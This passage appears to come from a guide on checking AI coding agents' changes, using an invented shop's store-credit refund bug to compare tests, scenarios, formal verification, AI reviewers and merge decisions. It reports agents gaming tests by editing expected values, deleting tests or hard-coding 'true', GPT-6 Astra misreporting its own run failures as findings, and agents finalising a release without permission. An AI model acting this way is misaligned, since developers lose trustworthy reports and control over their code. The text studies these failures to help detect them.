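### Tests that existed before the edit

The shop's old tests predate the new code, so nobody can have copied its mistakes into them. If they pass, that is good evidence that the edit hasn't broken what they check. But nobody wrote them to test store credit, so they may run very little of the new code.

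*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) measured how much of the changed code existing tests ran in 532 Java and 4,350 Python pull requests from five coding agents. The tests ran 61.5% of the changed executable lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines, so a passing result was not evidence that the new code worked.

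An agent can also alter existing tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, 2026) cites reports of agents that got past a failing test by editing its expected value or deleting the test. The study compared pull requests by agents and by people, but its data don't show whether agents weaken existing tests more often than people do. A developer can check a single change for weakened tests by looking for removed lines in the test files or by running the old versions of those files on the new code. If an old test fails, the failure needs an explanation, but it may be justified because some requests are meant to change what the test expects.

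### Tests the agent wrote with the edit

The agent's own tests can run the new code but, like its explanations, they may reflect the same misunderstandings as the code. A model can also pick up a mistake just by reading the code. If the program wrongly refunds 100 euros to the card, the model may treat this as the intended behaviour and write a test that expects 100.

*All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), a study of the test code in 33,596 agent pull requests, cites experiments in which models often wrote tests that passed because they matched the code's buggy behavior. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes similar earlier work in which models that saw faulty code could still write tests that exposed the fault, but wrote far fewer of them than models that saw a correct version. The paper also warns that although coverage can be a fair guide to how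 well tests find bugs when a model writes them from correct code, it is not necessarily informative when the code is faulty.

Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests written after faulty code had a fault-detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than the rate for tests written independently of the code.

A better model may not solve the problem. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that models that wrote more effective tests from corrected code were also misled more by faulty code (correlation 0.90). Perhaps more capable models describe the code they are given more accurately, including its faults.

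Milanese found that agents' tests contained an explicit check more often than people's tests in all three settings studied, with odds 1.6 to 2.4 times as high, so the results above don't mean that agents' tests are empty. Part of the difference between agents and people may come from the counting method, which missed checks made inside helper functions. An explicit check can also have the wrong expected value, as in the third row of the table.

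Reviewers can also look for mocks, which replace real components during a test. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) analysed more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 and found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks. The shop needs a mock of its card-payment company so that tests don't move real money. But if the mock accepts any amount and the test checks only that the shop requested a refund, the test will pass whether the request is for 70 euros or 100.

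The benchmark for coding agents in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a quick check to weed out some useless tests. It runs the agent's new tests on the program as it was before the edit, where they should fail. A test that passes both before and after the edit is no evidence that the edit did anything.

A developer can do the same, but this wouldn't expose the gap in the store-credit tests. All three files fail on the old program because their setup step tries to pay with credit, which the old shop doesn't accept. So the refund test looks meaningful, even though the only amount it checks is for an order paid entirely by card.

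### Tests written from the requirement

The developer knows something that the code doesn't contain, which is the shop's rule that the card gets back only what the customer paid by card. From that rule, they can work out the right amounts before looking at the code:

```
order = pay_order(total=100, credit=30)
refund = return_order(order)

check(refund.card == 70)
check(refund.credit == 30)
```

The first check fails on the agent's code and the second passes. The developer needs both, because a single check that the two refunds add up to 100 would catch this fault but would also pass if the code sent all 100 euros to the card and never restored the credit.

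Instead of writing the test by hand, the developer can give a model the rule and ask it to work out the expected amounts, preferably without showing it the new code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that tests caught more faults when a model took the expected results from a written description of the intended behaviour. The tests were still not reliable, and people had to check the expected results. For the refund, the developer would need to confirm the numbers 70 and 30, which is much less work than reading a 60-line test file to find what it omits.

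A developer can also do the same test by hand, buying the jacket with practice money, returning it, and checking both the card refund and the credit balance. The developer could easily check only the new feature, see that the 30 euros of credit are back, and forget to check the card refund. Using the shop can also reveal problems that nobody thought to write a test for, such as a confusing message at the checkout. But repeating these checks after every edit takes a person's time, while rerunning an automated test takes little effort.

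Once a fault is known, a model can be very good at writing a test that catches it if it returns. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests that a model wrote from a description of the bug and its fix caught 20 of 29 real faults, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 5. The comparison favours the model, because people had written their tests before the fault or without reference to it. The result supports asking an agent for a test once the refund fault is known, but it gives no reason to expect the agent's tests to find a new fault.

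### How far passing tests persuade reviewers

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about changes that had already passed CI. They were recruited through LinkedIn and open-source developers' public email addresses, and 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. For eight types of change, respondents rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to accept the change without asking for more explanation, first for a human-written version and then for an AI-generated one.

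| Type of change | Likely to accept from a person | Likely to accept from AI | Rated AI lower | Rated AI higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clean-up | 86.2% | 73.6% | 40.2% | 10.0% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 50.2% | 13.8% |
| Added tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% | 33.9% | 16.3% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% | 61.1% | 8.8% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 54.0% | 9.6% |
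| Code that does several things at once | 12.1% | 11.3% | 49.0% | 6.3% |
| Login and security | 8.4% | 5.4% | 17.2% | 4.6% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 7.5% |

The acceptance columns combine "likely" and "very likely". The last two columns compare each person's two ratings, and respondents not counted in either column gave the same rating twice.

For every type of change, more people rated the AI version lower than rated it higher. The gap was smallest for added tests (81 lower, 39 higher) and largest for refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does (146 lower, 21 higher). It makes sense that refactoring had the largest gap, because tests can check only some of a program's behaviour, so passing them is weak evidence that nothing changed.

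The survey probably exaggerates how much authorship matters. The AI question always came second, which encourages people to answer it differently, and its wording put more emphasis on human explanation, so Rahman, Alam and colleagues treat the gaps as upper bounds on the effect of authorship alone. The survey also recorded only what people said they would do, and no one observed them reviewing code.

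The store-credit feature is closest to the bottom row. Few respondents would accept a complex feature just because it passed CI, even if a person wrote it. The date clean-up could count as low-risk clean-up, which 73.6% would accept from an AI on that basis, or as refactoring, which 19.7% would. Treating it as refactoring is safer because other parts of the shop use the date code.

A companion paper, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), almost certainly reports answers to different questions from the same survey, so it should not count as independent support for these results. Both papers cover 239 practitioners from 31 countries, after excluding 22 of 261 responses, and they have the same four authors, recruitment methods and country counts. *Plausible Is Not Enough* adds that respondents relied less on tests as grounds for approving AI-authored changes, although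 they ran or inspected the tests more often.

### Whether maintainers would merge the code

The people who maintain a project may also refuse code that behaves correctly. Lu and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure how well agents' changes meet maintainers' standards. More than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. They listed what they would look for in a solution and marked some items as blocking, meaning they would not merge a change that didn't meet them.

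One task was to send every warning in a program through a new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program printed the same text either way, so a test of its output couldn't detect the difference. But if someone later changed where the new function sends warnings, the remaining lines would go to the wrong place. The maintainer had made this a blocking item.

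Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) announced a harder version of the benchmark in October. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than the previous version's. The new version also gives more weight to thoroughness, such as fixing a bug in a second place that the request didn't mention. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for a newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

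The 45.5% is an average score, not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. A solution that misses a blocking item gets zero, and one that meets them all gets a weighted score for everything on the list. Since no solution can score more than 100%, the share that met every blocking item must be at least 45.5% and could be much higher. The score also doesn't show how many solutions passed the tests and then failed for another reason, because some of the blocking items are tests. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure these agents.

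Other evidence suggests that maintainers require more than passing tests. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models with high scores on older, test-based benchmarks often wrote changes that maintainers would not accept.

### Judging by behaviour alone

Some teams have stopped reading code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team at StrongDM, a maker of access-management software, that works under the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People write the specifications, and agents write the code and revise it until it behaves as required.

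Ordinary tests were not enough because agents took shortcuts, such as making a function always return "true", which passed narrow tests but did nothing useful. McCarthy also points out that an agent can rewrite a test stored with the code to match whatever the code does.

The team turned to what it calls scenarios, which are accounts of a user completing a whole job with the software. It often keeps them outside the project. An AI model judges the results, and the team calculates:

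```
satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs
```

StrongDM's AI team runs its scenarios against working imitations of the outside services its software connects to, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. This lets it run thousands of scenarios an hour and try out failures that would be dangerous on the real services. Willison (2026), who visited the team, reports in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that agents built the imitations from the services' public documentation. Willison compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective.

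Reading code also misses faults, which strengthens the case for this approach. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment on file order, many reviewers missed the discount bug even when its file came first. A machine can test returns on a thousand orders without getting tired, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects to having the same kind of AI write the code and decide whether it works. Human testing is useful partly because the tester and the programmer make different assumptions, and those assumptions differ less when a model does both jobs. The article also asks who is responsible when code that nobody has looked at fails, and who would still be able to repair it. StrongDM partly answers the first objection because people choose the scenarios and can bring in assumptions the agents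 lack, but this helps only with behavior the scenarios cover.

In the invented shop, a scenario in which a customer returns an order paid partly with credit would trigger the fault, but the satisfaction score might not reveal it. If 20 of 1,000 simulated customers made such a return, the score could still be 98% even if all 20 returns were marked as failures. The judge might not even mark them as failures, since a customer who gets back 130 euros for a 100-euro jacket has little reason to complain. Someone would have to instruct the judge to also check whether the shop refunded too much.

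The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer has room for improvement. Willison puts this at about $20,000 a month and says the approach is far less interesting at that price. McCarthy's account is evidence that a capable team can work this way, but it doesn't establish how safe the results are because it gives no figures on how many faults reached customers. A small team could still adopt the cheapest part of the method by writing a few scenarios from the requirements and keeping them where the agent can't see them.

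### Proving a rule for every order

Even thousands of scenarios are only a sample of what customers might do. Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to prove that code obeys a stated rule in every case the rule covers. For a full return in the invented shop, the rule could be:

```
for every fully returned order:
    card refund   = card payment
    credit refund = credit used
```

The agent's code breaks the first line whenever a customer has used any credit. A verification tool would fail to prove the rule and might produce a counterexample, such as an order with 1 euro of credit, even if nobody had thought to test that case.

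Mitchell and Shaaban (2025), in *Position*, argue that the main obstacle to using formal verification in vibe coding is writing the specifications. The developer has to make them fit the application and keep them up to date, which gets harder when the code changes quickly. For example, the refund rule above needs more work if a customer returns one of two items, because the shop has to decide how to divide the refund between card and credit.

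Mitchell and Shaaban propose a tool that runs alongside the coding agent and shares this work. A model would turn the developer's requests into formal rules and explain each rule in plain language. The developer would approve or reject each one. The tool would then check the most important rules with the quickest suitable method and send any failure back to the agent to fix.

Their prototype does much less than that. It works with Claude Code on programs written in TypeScript and uses four templates for common mistakes. In a small example, an agent had added "shipped" and "cancelled" as order statuses but had not updated all the code that depends on them. The prototype added checks that stop the program from building unless every status is handled, and it flagged and fixed both resulting bugs. The paper calls the results promising but doesn't measure how well the prototype works on real projects.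 This kind of check wouldn't find the refund fault, because the shop handles the return and only gets the amount wrong.

Better models may make proofs easier to produce, but someone will still have to tell them which refund policy the shop wants. Developers who approve rules in plain language may also approve a wrong one. If the tool proposed the rule "a returned order refunds its full price to the card", a developer thinking of ordinary card payments might well approve it, and the tool could then prove that the faulty line obeys the rule.

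## Asking a second AI to review the change

Tests and formal rules only check what somebody thought to write down. A developer can also have a second AI read the change and look for faults that the tests and rules don't cover. The reviewer can be a different model or the same model in a new session.

### What an AI reviewer receives and returns

An AI reviewer is usually an agent itself, which receives the diff and can open the rest of the project. Depending on the tool, it may also read the original request, run commands and write its own tests. It comments on particular lines and sometimes gives a verdict on the whole change.

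Anthropic's *Code Review* describes how one commercial service works:

1. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different kind of problem.
2. A verification step compares each suspected problem with what the code actually does, to remove false alarms.
3. The service removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts each one on the line it concerns.

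"Important" marks a bug that the developer should fix before merging, "Nit" marks a minor issue, and "Pre-existing" marks a bug that existed before the change. The service doesn't approve or block anything. A review takes 20 minutes on average and typically costs $15 to $25.

The ranking can mislead. If the agent had left the shop's old refund line unchanged, a reviewer might label the refund fault "Pre-existing", even though that line was correct until the shop started accepting credit.

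Teams can change what the service reports by adding a file of instructions, which could include the shop's refund rule. Anthropic says teams commonly tell the reviewer to skip files such as lockfiles, which record the exact versions of a project's libraries. In the store-credit example, skipping lockfiles could leave part of the library upgrade unreviewed.

### Ninety patches that had passed their tests

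In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI reviewers in November 2026 on faults that ordinary tests had missed. They used 90 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, nearly all because they failed a stronger set of tests.

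Three Claude models each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers. Opus 5.5 is the strongest of the three and Haiku 5.5 is the cheapest. Each reviewer received the whole project and a description of the problem, and could run its own tests. It had to return "pass" or "fail" with its reasons, and could fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a significant fault.

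| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches rejected (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 18 | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 29 | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 30 | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 19 | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 22 | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 28 | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 12 | 2 | 0.2 cents |
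| Haiku 5.5, medium | 20 | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 27 | 4 | 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting let through 25 of the 55 wrong patches. The researchers estimate that one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark is wrong. At that rate, having Opus review patches at medium effort would raise the share that are correct from 83% of incoming patches to 91% of accepted ones, leaving about one accepted patch in 11 wrong.

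More effort helped all three models, although Sonnet's gain from low to high was not quite statistically significant. Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium effort, while the two cheaper models improved considerably. At high effort, the three models rejected similar numbers of wrong patches, and Haiku cost about a fifteenth as much as Opus. The sample is too small to show that the models are equally good.

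The reviewers may be better than the table suggests, because the stronger tests may be too strict. An AI model judged that 32 of the 55 wrong patches had failed a test of something the problem description did not require. Without those 32, Opus at high effort still accepted 8 of the remaining 23, and the advantage of high effort over low was no longer statistically significant for any model.

Two of the three researchers have a stake in the subject. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a product that has an AI review code before it enters the shared project, and Zhang belongs to the same organisation. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, wrote the analysis scripts, computed every statistic and drafted the paper. The researchers reviewed the result, but nobody independently checked the AI's judgements about the strict tests or about what the reviewers' comments meant. However, the researchers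 registered the plan for the Opus part in advance and published the data, and their main finding is unfavourable to a product like Trust My Bot.

### Reading the comments as well as the verdict

The reviewers' comments often contained more useful information than their verdicts. Across all nine settings, the models accepted a wrong patch 290 times. In 111 of those reviews, the comments described the fault that made the patch wrong, which a developer who read only the verdict would have missed. But Shen and colleagues did not analyse the comments on correct patches that passed, so the study doesn't show how many false problems a developer would also have to check.

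Comments are most useful when a person can check them quickly. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a concrete input and its result, or a command and its output. For the invented shop, such a comment might read: "An order for 100 euros, with 30 paid in credit, refunds 100 to the card." The developer can confirm this by returning one such order, without trusting the reviewer. They have no similarly quick way to check a report of no problems.

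An AI reviewer, like the "judge" in Heander and colleagues' design, is therefore better at choosing which parts of a change a person should review first than at deciding which parts they can skip.

### Giving the reviewer the agent's trajectory

A finished diff doesn't show what the coding agent assumed or which checks it ran. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI reviewer finds more problems when it has the agent's trajectory as well as the diff.

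In one task, an agent was adding a feature to a Python data-conversion library. While working, it wrote that the new code would still call any conversion functions that developers had supplied. The reviewer read this message, ran the new code to test the claim, and found that the code bypassed such a function.

In one study, three coding-agent set-ups each carried out 113 programming tasks, producing 339 implementations. To create a list of known problems, a model compared each implementation with a reference solution and wrote 882 comments in total. In a separate check on 100 pull requests written by people, comments produced in a similar way covered 81% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised.

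GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then reviewed the implementations through two different tools. The researchers measured recall, the share of the 882 comments that the model's comments matched.

| What the reviewer used besides the code | Recall | Recall for problems that made a task fail | Median cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (diff-only review) | 23.0% | 22.9% | $0.36–0.56 |
| Full trajectory, with no special procedure | 25.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
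| Only the user's and agent's messages | 29.0% | 30.8% | $0.45–0.60 |
| Full trajectory, selecting useful evidence before reading the code | 27.8% | 31.7% | $0.60–0.91 |
| Full trajectory, first turned into a map of questions linked to evidence | 30.4% | 40.4% | $1.13–2.06 |
| Full trajectory, consulted only after reading the code | 27.1% | 32.5% | $0.71–1.06 |

The recall figures are averages over six combinations of coding set-up and review tool, and the cost ranges run from the lowest to the highest median among those combinations.

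The last four methods raised recall by 4.05 to 7.32 percentage points over diff-only review. Full access with no special procedure raised it by only 2.83 points and helped in just four of the six combinations. The reviewer retrieved only about 10% of the trajectory's text.

Reviews using the map found the most problems, especially problems that had made a task fail, though there were only 51 of these. They also took longer, with medians of 3.2 to 7.1 minutes compared with 1.9 to 2.4 for diff-only reviews. Using the messages alone gave most of the overall gain for at most 14 cents more per review, so they are a better first choice for routine changes.

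Some of the gain may come from knowing what the user asked for, rather than from the rest of the trajectory. The diff-only reviewer did not receive the task description, while every other reviewer could find it in the trajectory or the messages. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because nearly all the questions in the maps cited the agent's actions or their results, but a fairer comparison would have given every reviewer the task description.

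The study also did not measure how many of the reviewer's comments were wrong. The map's higher score did not come simply from more comments, though, since reviewers made 1,994 with the map and 1,945 without any trajectory. In every combination, diff-only review also found some problems that review with the map missed.

In the store-credit example, suppose the trajectory contains the message "the existing refund function already handles the card payment correctly". A reviewer could test that claim on an order paid partly with credit and find the fault, or it could accept the claim without testing it.

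### How developers respond to AI comments

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 review comments by three AI tools in 341 Python projects on GitHub. The paper counted a comment as resolved when someone had marked its discussion as resolved.

| Review tool | Comments | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
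| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

Overall, 71% of the comments were resolved, but developers may have agreed with fewer, because a person can also mark a discussion as resolved after dismissing the comment. Luo and colleagues cite a study of developers' feedback on 31,073 CodeRabbit comments, in which developers rejected 56.3% of the comments. People may be more likely to reply when they disagree, so the true rate of agreement could lie between the two results.

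Copilot's higher rate is also weak evidence that it is the best reviewer. Many of its resolved comments were about documentation or alternative ways to write the code, while at least 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex were about missing or incorrect functionality. A developer can usually fix a misleading description faster than a faulty calculation.

Most of the 15,652 unresolved comments received no reply, so nobody knows why developers left them. The researchers read 470 of the 1,056 discussions that did contain a reply. In 114 of these, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. Among the rest, the most common reasons for not acting were:

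- The code was intentional (112 discussions), for example because it suited a constraint of the project that the tool didn't know about.
- The comment was wrong (67), usually because it reported a problem that did not exist.
- The developer disagreed with the comment or questioned it (39).

Experienced contributors wrote 81 of the 112 replies that defended code as intentional. They may have known about decisions not recorded in the project. A newcomer, or a vibe coder with little knowledge of the code, might have made the suggested change and broken something that worked.

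Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made code change and 64.6% of those that did not. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for features such as the comment's length and clarity. A concrete fix may show that the reviewer understood the problem, but GitHub also lets developers apply it directly, so convenience could explain part of the difference. The fix is also AI-written code, so it needs the same checks as the original change.

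### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer helps most when it catches faults the first one misses. Of the 55 wrong patches in Shen and colleagues' study, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, but both rejected 22 of the same ones. If their successes had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 14. Using both would have caught 34, only five more than Opus alone. Some of the overlap may be because the two models come from the same family, but some faults may also be easier for any reviewer to find.

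A model may be worse at reviewing its own code. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, when given only the diff, found 16–17% of the known problems in code it had written, compared with 24–28% in code by the other two models. Its own code had fewer known problems, so those that remained may have been harder to find. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the reference comments, so the experiment could not count any problem it missed both when writing those comments and when reviewing the code.

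Models can also be biased towards their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. A newer model therefore may not judge its own code fairly.

A second AI that relies on an agent's account of its own work could repeat the agent's mistakes. In a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs in an experiment could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

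These are good reasons to choose a reviewer from a different model family. The experiments above don't show how much that helps, because none compared same-family and different-family reviewers on the same code.

A different model can still make the same wrong guess as the coding agent if it lacks the same information. If the request to add store credit never mentioned refunds, both models would have to infer the shop's refund policy from the code, where the faulty line makes a full card refund look intentional. The developer can prevent this by giving the reviewer the shop's refund rule and asking it to test an order paid partly with credit.

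## Deciding whether to accept, split, return or discard the change

In the invented example, the developer now knows that the refund code gives away money, the date clean-up looks harmless, and nobody has explained the library upgrade. They can decide on each part of the 620-line change separately.

| Decision | What happens | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The change joins the shared code | The checks cover the ways it could do harm, and someone can maintain it |
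| Split | The developer separates the chunks and decides on each | The parts differ in purpose or risk |
| Return | The agent gets the change back with a problem to fix | The design is sound and the developer can say what is wrong |
| Discard | The developer throws the work away, perhaps to start again | Nobody needs it, the design is wrong, or checking it would take longer than redoing it |

The choice depends on how much harm a fault could do, how easily the team could undo it, how much doubt remains, and who will maintain the code. The developer has to weigh these together, because the level of doubt that is acceptable in a change to page layout should stop a change to refunds.

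### Risk

Meta uses risk to decide which changes need a human reviewer at all. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that can add low-risk changes to the company's code without a person reading them. Most changes that AI tools generate must pass three checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code that falls under financial-reporting law, and tools that Meta has not approved for the system.
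2. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident in a running product. Depending on the source, only the safest 20% or 50% of changes go on to the next check.
3. A language model reads the code. It approves the change only if it finds every edit to be of a safe kind, such as removing unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

A change that fails any check goes to a person. The store-credit feature would almost certainly fail the third check, because it changes how the shop handles money.

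RADAR also uses past results. Meta's coding agent works from reusable instructions for particular jobs, such as removing unused code. An instruction qualifies only if its changes caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and people rarely reversed or rejected them. This record is much like what a reviewer learns about a colleague over time. It works for a job that an agent repeats thousands of times, but not for a one-off feature, which has no such record.

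By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to the codebase. Developers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and incidents were one-fiftieth as common. RADAR selects changes that look safe, so we would expect low rates whoever reviewed them. A fairer test would compare them with equally low-risk changes that people had reviewed. Still, the results suggest that a company can identify many changes that rarely cause trouble, which leaves its reviewers more time for the rest.

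### Ease of undoing

A team can usually reverse a code change in minutes, but it can't always undo what the code did in the meantime. Suppose that before anyone notices the refund fault, 40 customers each return an order on which they used 30 euros of credit. Restoring the old code won't recover the 1,200 euros the shop has lost.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, by Tang and colleagues, shows a similar difference between code and its effects. It examines 16,118 episodes in which developers pushed back against an agent. In 90.5% of them, the developer lost only effort or trust, and another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse, and in only one of these was the damage mainly to the code. The others included an agent that finalised a release without permission and one that deleted unsaved work.

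These figures probably understate serious damage, because they include only problems that a developer noticed and complained about in the recorded conversation. For example, a refund error that an accountant found two months later would not be included. An AI model also judged the severity of each episode, and it agreed with human experts on only 64% of a sample.

### Splitting a change so that each part still runs

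If a team accepts the parts of a change separately, it can later undo one and keep the others. Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) point out in *AtomicCommitBench* that a version upgrade bundled with a change in behaviour is harder to reverse safely. In the example, if the library upgrade broke the shop's search page, undoing the combined change would also remove store credit.

Splitting a change by file, the obvious method, can leave the program broken when only some of the parts have been applied. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, give the example of a program that looks up its default storage method in a list. One edit replaces `local` with `sqlite` in the list, and another changes the default from `local` to `sqlite`. The two edits belong in one chunk because, if a developer applies either one alone, the program looks for an entry that isn't in the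 list and fails to load.

Jiang and colleagues tried several ways of splitting 131 agent-written changes into parts. They counted a version of the program as able to run if the project's tests loaded, even if those tests failed, which is a low standard. Splitting by file produced at least one version that could not run for 27.5% of the changes, and making each block of changed lines a separate part did so for 37.4%. Their tool, RucTangle, has an agent group the edits by purpose and then checks the program after each part. If a check fails, the tool tries another order, then has the agent regroup the edits, and finally merges parts until the program runs. Every version it produced could run, with a median of eight parts per change.

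The researchers also tested whether a split history helps AI agents repair changes, using 453 changes that had broken working tests. With RucTangle's history, one model's success rate rose from 26.9% to 31.3% and another's from 30.8% to 36.0%. Of four further models tried on a smaller sample, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. RucTangle also ran the failing tests on the intermediate versions to find the part that had probably caused the failure, and passed this result to the repairing agent. Two other splitting methods without this extra help raised success by only 0.5 to 1.9 points, so the search, which depends on having versions that run, may account for much of the gain.

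A developer can ask an agent to split the change, but will need to check its groups. Lin and colleagues took 800 series of changes from 10 Python projects, combined each into one large change, and asked four agent set-ups to divide it again. The parts nearly always applied cleanly in order. Their match with the original developers' grouping ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A perfect match is too much to expect because developers can reasonably divide the same work in different ways, but some of the errors were plain mistakes, such as putting unrelated edits together because they were in the same file. The models were older ones, including GPT-5.4, and newer models may do better.

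### What reviewers do with remaining doubt

Checking a change never removes all doubt about it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) reports what 239 software practitioners say they do about the doubt that remains. Each person answered matched questions about pull requests written by people and those generated mainly by AI.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
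| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Size of the change affects initial trust | 45.0% | 57.7% |
| **Main ground for approval** | | |
| Own reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation of the change | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| **If doubt remains and time runs out** | | |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
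| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Block until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |

All the differences in the table are statistically significant except those for explanations and for asking another reviewer.

Based on each reviewer's two ratings, 64.9% trusted the AI-generated change less at first, 24.3% trusted both changes equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-generated change more. The typical drop was one point on a five-point scale, about the same for experienced and inexperienced reviewers.

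Respondents also based their trust in colleagues' changes and AI-generated changes on different things. For a colleague's change, they most often selected the author's track record (77.9%). For an AI-generated change, 57.5% selected the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, and only 32.3% selected the reputation of the AI tool.

Tests became a weaker reason to approve, even though more people said they would run or inspect them (65.0% compared with 52.1%). These answers are compatible because a reviewer can use a test to investigate the refund code and still want to work out for themselves what happens when a customer has used credit.

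Respondents' own reasoning became their main ground for approving AI-generated code, even though fewer said they check difficult logic by simulating it in their heads (46.2%, against 56.4% for other code). More said they would rewrite part of the logic themselves (20.5% against 11.1%), so perhaps some of them reason by running and rebuilding code instead of reading it. They may also have described how they would like to review code instead of how they do.

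The question about remaining doubt concerned a part that was "probably not wrong" but that the reviewer could not verify in time. Blocking the change is a safe answer, but by itself it leaves the next step unclear. Requesting specific evidence makes that step clear, and an agent can respond quickly. For the refund code, the reviewer could ask to see the card and credit refunds for one order paid for with both.

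More evidence was needed for an AI-generated change than for a human-written one, according to 61.1% of respondents, while 27.6% said they needed about the same. In their own words, 158 people explained why AI-generated changes are harder to approve. The most common reason, given by 64 of them, was that the AI might be missing the project's context and rules. Others mentioned code that looks right but isn't (46) and changes that are too large (42). However, about half the respondents kept the same ground for approval in both cases, and missing or weak tests would make 47.7% pause a review of a human-written change and 46.9% pause a review of an AI-generated one.

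Like the answers about CI, these are self-reported, and the questions about human-written changes always came first. Respondents may also have pictured larger or riskier changes when they thought of AI. The survey therefore can't establish how much of the difference comes from authorship itself. Experiments that vary only whether the code is labelled as human-written or AI-written have had mixed results.

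### Someone who can answer for the evidence

Unclear ownership would lead 29.3% of respondents to pause their review of an AI-generated change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. This was the largest difference for any of the reasons for pausing. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as a problem of "evidence ownership", meaning that a reviewer needs to know who can back up the claims made for a change.

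In the store-credit example, all tests pass, but the agent wrote the new ones, and a developer who simply forwards its summary can't say whether any of them checks the refund on an order paid partly with credit. A developer who writes a test from the shop's refund rule can explain where the expected 70 and 30 euros come from and what the test leaves out, such as a customer who returns only one of two items.

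Respondents seemed to want this kind of commitment more than a named maintenance owner. When asked what would help them review efficiently, 33.9% chose the statement "I can explain and maintain this change" for AI-generated code, compared with 16.3% for human-written code. The share who chose a named owner hardly differed (12.6% and 13.8%). A summary of which parts came from an AI and which a person had edited was also more popular for AI-generated code (35.6%, compared with 11.7%). A reviewer with such a summary would still need someone to explain why the refund is right.

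Evidence ownership is the researchers' interpretation of the survey answers. The survey did not test whether changes with a committed owner cause fewer problems, but ownership is still a sensible condition for accepting code because somebody will have to repair the refund calculation when the shop's policy changes.

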